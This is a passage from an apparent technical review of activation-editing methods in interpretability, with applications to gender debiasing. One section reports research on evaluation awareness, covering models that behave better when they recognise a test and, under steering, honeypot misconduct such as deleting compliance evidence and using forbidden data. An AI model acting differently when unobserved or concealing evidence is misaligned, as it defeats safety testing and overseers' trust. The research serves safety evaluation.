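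They also tried a version of the CL loss that compares h′ with the target only within the learned subspaces, and trained with it alone. The test used artificial states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. Divergence along the two features fell by 78%, from 0.032 with the usual DAS loss to 0.007 with the CL loss, and accuracy was almost the same, at 99.7% and 99.9%. The 99.9% is good evidence for the learned subspace, because the CL loss never used the network's answers. Subspaces learned with the CL loss also worked better when they were trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse.

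However, restricting the comparison to the subspace provides less protection. In the (x, 0, x) example, swapping along any of the three directions gives the new state the target's coordinate along that direction, so the restricted loss is −½ in every case, including the misleading one.

Both versions require natural states labelled with the value of each variable, so the researcher must already have a hypothesis. The target is an average, which can be unnatural when the natural states lie along a curve. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the restricted version only in simple settings and that it does not single out harmful divergence.

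### Staying close to natural states

Another approach is to project a distorted state onto a region that natural states occupy. Grant and colleagues did this in the four-number example, where the region consisted of all weighted averages of natural states from the intended class. Such a region can be too large. If the natural states lie on a circle, for example, it includes the empty centre.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, estimate the region separately around each state. Their method erases a concept in small steps:

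1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest natural states and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, giving more weight to directions of greater variation.
3. Shrink the state's component along the result, moving the state no further than a fixed fraction of its average distance to those neighbours.
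4. Repeat, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

In the opening example, a probe that reads x₁ gives the direction (1, 0). Natural states vary only along (1, 1), so projecting the probe's direction onto that line gives (½, ½), and the erasure changes both entries equally.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models and three concepts. One test removed gender from the representations of short biographies while trying to preserve the person's profession. They measured leakage, which is how much more accurate a newly trained nonlinear probe is than always guessing the most common class. They also limited the drop in accuracy on the information they wanted to preserve. The table compares their best version, which starts with LEACE and a second quick erasure, to the same procedure without the constraint. Each cell gives the leakage in percentage points, then how many of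 the 39 settings allowed the method to stay within the limit.

| Largest permitted loss of other information | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

The projection may not explain all of the large difference, because the unconstrained version also used one fixed step setting for every state, while the constrained version adjusted it to each state's neighbours. For each limit, Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage on the test data, which makes both versions look better than they are. Leakage and preservation were both measured with probes, so they don't show how the rest of the language model would respond to the altered states.

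The method took about eight minutes to erase gender, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. Avitan and colleagues expect the method to estimate the region poorly where natural states are sparse or the region curves sharply.

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) also uses projection, but only when an attention head's activation has drifted past a threshold. It reports better results than three other steering methods on mathematics, code and molecule generation. However, the region it projects onto comes from runs with correct outputs, so the projection might help by pulling the model towards correct answers rather than by making its states more realistic.

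A researcher can also limit how far a push can go. Instead of adding a vector, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, move the state part of the way towards the centre μ of a natural cluster:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

where α is between 0 and 1. To find the clusters, they fitted up to 32,000 Gaussians to 100 million activations from a layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. Steering towards these centres beat steering with SAE features in most settings, typically by a factor of about two on coherence and match to the intended concept. The comparison changed both the target and the way of moving towards it, so it doesn't show how much interpolation contributed.

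Interpolation prevents overshooting, but the states between two natural ones may be unnatural if the natural distribution is curved. Interpolation also removes information unrelated to the target. If two inputs have states a distance D apart, moving both a fraction α of the way towards the same centre leaves them (1 − α)D apart. At α = 1 every input has the same state, so the method is equivalent to ablation with a constant.

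### Generative models as correctors

Averages and flat surfaces are crude descriptions of where natural states lie. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model to learn the distribution itself, using one billion activations from the residual stream of Llama models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, as image generators do. During training, Luo and colleagues mixed each natural state h with Gaussian noise ε,

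h_t = (1 − t)h + tε

and trained a network to predict ε − h, the direction from the state to the noise. Following the opposite direction in small steps leads from noise back to a plausible state. To correct a distorted state, they mix it with noise up to t = 0.5 and then remove the noise in 20 steps.

They checked the generated states with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of states. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance from real states was 0.53 for states generated with their largest corrector and 1.99 for SAE reconstructions. The distance between two sets of real states was 0.22. This is encouraging, but Finlayson and colleagues' artificial states showed that matching those statistics isn't enough to make states realistic.

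Correction improved steering in all three applications (SAE features, personality traits and positive sentiment). At the same fluency, text generated with correction expressed the intended concept more strongly, as rated by a language model. The gain was largest when the added vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

Better text is only indirect evidence of more natural states, because a method can evidently produce good text without being explicitly trained to keep the states natural. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move activations in several small steps, using a loss that rewards suitable text and has no term for realism. On concepts absent from its training, the network scored 1.015 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 0.762 for prompting.

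Correction has a more basic problem in experiments that remove information, because the corrector may put the information back. Suppose the natural states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. A researcher sets x₁ to 0 in the state (1, 1), giving (0, 1). An ideal corrector adds noise, then moves to (1, 1) if the two noisy entries sum to more than 0 and to (−1, −1) otherwise. With t = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5(ε₁ + ε₂), which is positive 76% of the time. The table shows how often the corrector ends at (1, 1) at different noise levels. It would do so 50% of the time if the result carried no information about the original state.

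| Noise level t | Starting from the ablated state (0, 1) | Starting from the undistorted state (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 57.0% | 63.8% |

With little noise, the corrector almost always restores the deleted value from x₂. With a lot of noise, it restores the value less often, but it also destroys most of the information in the undistorted state. No noise level removes the information in x₁ while keeping that in x₂, because both contain the same information.

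Luo and colleagues tested adding directions, not ablating them, so their results don't show how often a corrector undoes a removal in a real model. They acknowledge that adding noise loses information and suggest giving the corrector access to the clean activation. In an ablation experiment, that would make it even easier for the corrector to restore the deleted information. Their corrector treats each token's state separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between positions, such as a state about Rome in a sentence about Paris.

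Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied the same kind of corrector to ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. They pushed its states towards higher or lower values of three chemical properties, such as electric charge, while the model repeatedly rewrote parts of a protein. Pushing up and pushing down had clearly different results with correction, but nearly the same result without it, except at the largest size. The correction also shifted the properties even without a push, so they had to subtract that shift. Any experiment that adds a corrector needs the same control run, with the correction but no distortion.

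A single correction made a pushed state look typical again, as measured by the corrector's own loss. This measure is biased in the corrector's favour because the same model produced the corrected states. When Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, the resulting states were no more typical with correction than without it. These states were reachable because they came from real inputs, but the proteins themselves had become unusual.

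The same kind of model can be useful without changing the state. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, so a researcher could report how unnatural a distortion is without restoring the information it removed.

### The case for breaking correlations

A distortion can give precise results even when it puts the network in an unnatural state. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a small network that compresses colours into four numbers and reconstructs the colours from them. Its natural states lie on a sphere of radius 1, and removing the direction for red moves them off it. The resulting reconstruction error nevertheless followed each colour's squared similarity to red almost exactly (R² = 0.99). This was a favourable case, because training had tied red to a known direction and the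 researchers picked the model in which interventions were most selective.

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain models have argued over the same issue, because they can fill in the missing inputs in two ways. The model discussed earlier outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. In this case, both have a mean of 0 and equal 1 on the data point being explained.

One rule fills in a missing input with values drawn independently of the known one, which breaks the correlation between them. Knowing x₁ gives an output of 1. Knowing only x₂ gives an average output of 0, because the values filled in for x₁ don't depend on x₂. Revealing x₁ therefore adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and revealing x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

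The other rule preserves the correlation by filling in values that fit the known input. Knowing x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so either input alone gives an output of 1. Whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets a score of one half, although the model never uses x₂.

In 2020, Janzing and colleagues argued for breaking the correlation, because the question is what the model does with its inputs, and that calls for setting an input directly, as in an experiment. Frye and colleagues argued the same year for preserving the correlation, because breaking it makes the scores depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, and the training data doesn't determine those outputs. The table shows how the choice affects the scores for three models that give the same output on every natural input. Each cell gives the score of x₁, then that of x₂.

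| Model's output | Breaking the correlation | Respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2, −1 | ½, ½ |

It makes sense for all three models to get the same scores if you want to know what you can learn about the output from the inputs, but those scores don't show how each model calculates its output.

Researchers who study internal features usually want to know how the network calculates its answer, so Janzing and colleagues' argument applies well. The later part of a network is a function of the internal state, and a researcher can set any entry of that state directly. Distortions that preserved correlations would treat features that are present but unused as important, which is the mistake in probing that distortions are meant to correct. Frye and colleagues' objection also applies, because a state with a broken correlation can activate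 a hidden pathway.

Pixels and words are given in advance, but the researcher chooses which directions to treat as features. The researcher could, for example, replace x₁ and x₂ with their average, u = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and half their difference, d = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The first model's output is then u + d, and d is 0 on every natural input. Both rules give u a score of 1 and d a score of 0, so they no longer disagree, even though the model is the same. They disagree again if the researcher scores x₁ and x₂ separately.

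Because a network computes its layers in order, researchers can also run a test that is rarely possible with inputs. Suppose a later layer computes x₂ from x₁. If the researcher changes x₁ before that layer, x₂ changes with it, and the two stay consistent without a corrector. The researcher can then repeat the run while holding x₂ at its original value, which breaks the correlation. If the output changes by the same amount in both runs, the effect of x₁ doesn't depend on the change in x₂. The test doesn't work when x₁ and x₂ are both computed from a common earlier source, because changing x₁ alone then breaks the correlation in the first run too.

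## What has the method shown about models in use?

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that researchers chose for their simplicity, but distortions have also had more practical uses. Developers have used them to check whether a language model behaves well in safety tests because it recognises the tests, and researchers have used them to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's occupations.

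### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Before releasing a language model, developers test it in invented situations where it could do harm. A model that recognises such a situation as a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so good results could be falsely reassuring. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, sometimes shows in the model's output, but a model can also represent the situation as a test without any sign of this in the text. Making the test look more realistic changes the situation as well as the recognition, whereas distorting the model's internal representations can leave the test unchanged.

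In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, described an experiment of this kind. Some of the directions it used came from SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Four others were differences between the model's activations at the last token of two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". During each test, the researchers pushed the state away from one of these directions:

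h′ = h − s·v

Here v is the direction and s sets the size of the push. Unlike ablating an SAE latent, the push subtracts the same amount however active the latent is. If a latent's strength is 1 and the push removes 3, that leaves −2, although the latent itself is never negative. The experiment therefore shows the effect of pushing away from "this is a test", perhaps past neutral, and not just of losing that information.

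The team chose the size of the push by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the text, and excluded garbled transcripts. The main test was a set of honeypots, scenarios in which the model could do something unethical and apparently get away with it. Taking such an opportunity counts as a misaligned action. The table also gives the results for two other tests.

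| Test | Output mentions being tested (no push) | Misaligned actions (no push) | Misaligned actions with a push | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 (no push) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, every direction significantly reduced mentions of testing in the output, but most produced misaligned actions on 5% of prompts or fewer, and some on none. The sabotage result is weak on its own because "a few per cent" of 50 prompts is one to a few cases, and even three cases against none would give a p-value of about 0.25 in a standard test. On financial crimes, the output rarely mentioned testing even without the push, so there was less to suppress.

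### Why did behaviour get worse?

To check whether any strong enough push would make the model behave badly, Anthropic pushed along ten random SAE features with the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by less, and none caused a misaligned action on the honeypots. This is good evidence that the choice of SAE feature mattered. The control is less exact for the four contrastive directions, because their lengths varied and the random features matched only the length of the chosen SAE features.

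A more specific worry is that the push impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a company's assistant that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is due, and the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally it refuses. When the researchers pushed its state away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation with a user", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, with no reasoning about the deletion in its output. Anthropic notes that this lack of reasoning is unusual when the model misbehaves without a push. It could mean that the model was taking whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning had got worse.

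Another transcript is hard to explain by a general loss of reasoning. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the data policy. It could therefore still identify the rule and apply it to the case. But one transcript isn't enough to rule out a general loss of reasoning, and a filter for garbled text won't catch a subtler loss of judgement. Anthropic calls for better ways to measure degradation and to choose the size of the push. It would also help to run ordinary reasoning tests with the same push and report the scores next to the misaligned actions.

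The directions might also mix evaluation awareness with something else, such as a general tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts contain nothing about good or bad conduct and the SAE features don't appear to encode it either.

The team repeated the experiment in automated audits, where another model acts out longer scenarios with the model under test and scores its behaviour. They used 50 scenarios and a weaker push, because the stronger one degraded the model over several turns. At least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the largest increases were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

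Across the audits, settings where the output mentioned testing less often tended to have more concerning behaviour. Anthropic points out that the internal representation might both restrain the model and lead it to mention the test, or that writing "this looks like a test" might itself restrain the model. The deleted-files case is slight evidence for the first explanation, because the model's normal response to that scenario didn't mention testing, yet the push changed what it did.

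### Evidence from undistorted runs

Anthropic also checked whether these directions matter on normal runs. It found that the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on honeypots during training. Suppressing the feature made behaviour worse, so its increased activity probably explains some of the apparent improvement from training.

The researchers also sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often, without altering its activations. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of the chosen features only weakly predicted which ones were misaligned, so it explains little of the variation in behaviour from one response to the next.

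The same earlier version responded more strongly to the push. For almost every direction, it stopped mentioning testing altogether, and on the honeypots it sometimes took misaligned actions more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The final version never did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, even with the most effective push. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that later training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

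That conclusion seems right for these tests, but the 9% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It could be too low, because the final version still sometimes mentioned being tested, or too high, because impaired reasoning may have caused some of the actions. It is also the highest figure from several directions, at a push size chosen to produce visible effects.

### Later Claude models

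Anthropic reported that in audits of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, the intervention modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. It had limited effects in other tests. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this result in *Claude Opus 4.6*, adds that the intervention reduced the model's spoken awareness of being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, a small change in behaviour is hard to interpret, because the model may still have recognised the test, which the experiment was meant to prevent.

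Anthropic offers two readings of the rise in cooperation with misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and the test results would be accurate. Thezvi thinks this should be easy to check. One way would be to suppress the same representation during real attempts at misuse. If cooperation rises there too, the representation also protects against real misuse.

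Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but again called the effect modest overall. It also used the word "modest" about evaluation awareness in June 2026, when it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors.

Some of the later evidence comes from reading internal states instead of changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, a system that turns an activation into a written description. Researchers used it on an early version of the model, mostly with transcripts that had already raised concern. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, which the model handled well, the descriptions referred to graded exercises, although nothing in the conversation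 mentioned grading.

In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model took the situation to be fake and then did something unauthorised. So evaluation awareness may make behaviour worse as well as better, for instance when harm seems to have no real victims. Suppressing it could increase misaligned actions in some scenarios and reduce them in others. Results for each type of scenario would therefore be more informative than an overall average, which could hide both effects.

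*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) compares how often such readings linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in the audits. They did so in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because the percentages depend on another model's judgement that the awareness shaped a choice. Without distorting the audited model's internal representations, nobody knows whether it would have chosen differently.

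### Tests outside the developers

Researchers without access to Claude's activations can run similar experiments on models whose weights are public. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests six such models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It builds a direction from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then adds or subtracts the direction while the model answers questions. These prompts differ both in whether the model is talking to an AI and in whether it is being tested, so the direction may represent both differences. Anthropic's comparison of fictional and real scenarios avoids this problem, but being fictional isn't quite the same as being a test. Anthropic used several directions with different flaws, which makes it less likely that one flaw explains the whole result.

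One difficulty with all of these experiments is that nobody knows how the model would behave if it were sure it was not being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when tested. Researchers then know how the model was trained to behave outside tests, and can check whether suppressing evaluation awareness brings out that behaviour. Success would show that the method can work, but it may still fail on a model that acquired its evaluation awareness in ordinary training, where the representation could be more complicated.

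### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The second application is easier to judge, because researchers have data that show what the right behaviour is. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used short professional biographies to train a classifier on top of a language model. In the training data, the professors were men and the nurses were women, so a classifier could do perfectly by learning either profession or gender. Their method, SHIFT, tries to remove the reliance on gender without using any data in which the two come apart:

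1. Find the SAE features that have the largest effect on the classifier's answer.
2. Look at the text that activates each feature and decide whether it concerns the profession.
3. Switch off the features that don't.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the features that remain.

Some of the features responded to terms from medicine or academia. Others simply detected the word "he" or women's names.

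Researchers score the result on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. The first two rows of the table show what two ideal classifiers would score if the four groups were equal in size. The last row shows the result that *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports for switching off features from a general-purpose SAE. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
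|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only gender | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Uses only profession | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Gender features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |

The edited classifier is much closer to the second row than to the first, but some bias remains. Let t be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and u its accuracy on the other two groups. With equal groups,

(t + u)/2 = 88.5 and (t + 100 − u)/2 = 54.0

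so t is 92.5% and u is 84.5%. People who fit the pattern in the training data still have an advantage of eight points. Almost all of it comes from one group. The group at 76% must be either female professors or male nurses, and the other of those two is then at 93%.

*Decoding Dark Matter* reports that this edit reduced the reliance on gender more than concept bottleneck probing did, an alternative that doesn't use SAE features, and that most of the improvement came from the switching-off step. Specialised SAEs, trained to capture rarer concepts in one subject area, raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by a further 12.5%. They captured features in what the general SAE had left as unexplained error, so part of the remaining bias probably came from gender information that the general SAE had missed.

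In that comparison, the researchers chose which features to switch off by trying between 1 and 200 of those most responsible for the gender score on the balanced set. Anyone with a balanced set could train an unbiased classifier on it directly. The result shows that the specialised SAEs contain better features for this purpose, but not that a person would have picked them out.

### Are SAE features needed?

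A simpler alternative is to switch off individual neurons. Marks and colleagues couldn't run a fair version of this, because they couldn't tell from a neuron's activity whether it had more to do with gender or with profession. Instead, they gave the neuron method an advantage by using the balanced set to choose neurons that raised the gender-based probabilities. The need for this help counts in favour of SAE features, since SHIFT is meant to work without balanced data.

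Researchers may not need to trace how the features affect the answer through the rest of the network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a sparse linear classifier on the SAE features, ranking the features by their weights, and setting the gender-related ones to zero by hand. Its comparison on three language models includes SHIFT and an ordinary linear probe on the same SAE features. If the probe does as well as SHIFT once the same features are set to zero, the benefit comes from having readable features rather than from tracing their effects.

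Training a new classifier on the original biased biographies after the edit may bring the bias back, because any trace of gender in the remaining features is still a useful clue. If accuracy on the balanced set improves anyway, that is stronger evidence that the edit left little usable gender information.

People also have to judge the features correctly, as *FIND* (2020) shows. Annotators looked at word clouds of the phrases that activated each feature in a text classifier, then disabled the features they thought irrelevant. When the classifier predicted occupations, some features mixed gender with occupation, responding to phrases such as "his surgical expertise". Disabling features reduced the classifier's gender bias without a severe loss of accuracy.

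On two datasets for detecting abusive language, the same procedure unexpectedly increased gender bias. One possible reason is that the word clouds poorly represented what the features did. Many features also responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, so it was unclear whether to disable them. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, an average of 18 out of 30. This reduced the bias on both datasets by every measure but one, which stayed about the same, but it also removed features that detected abuse.
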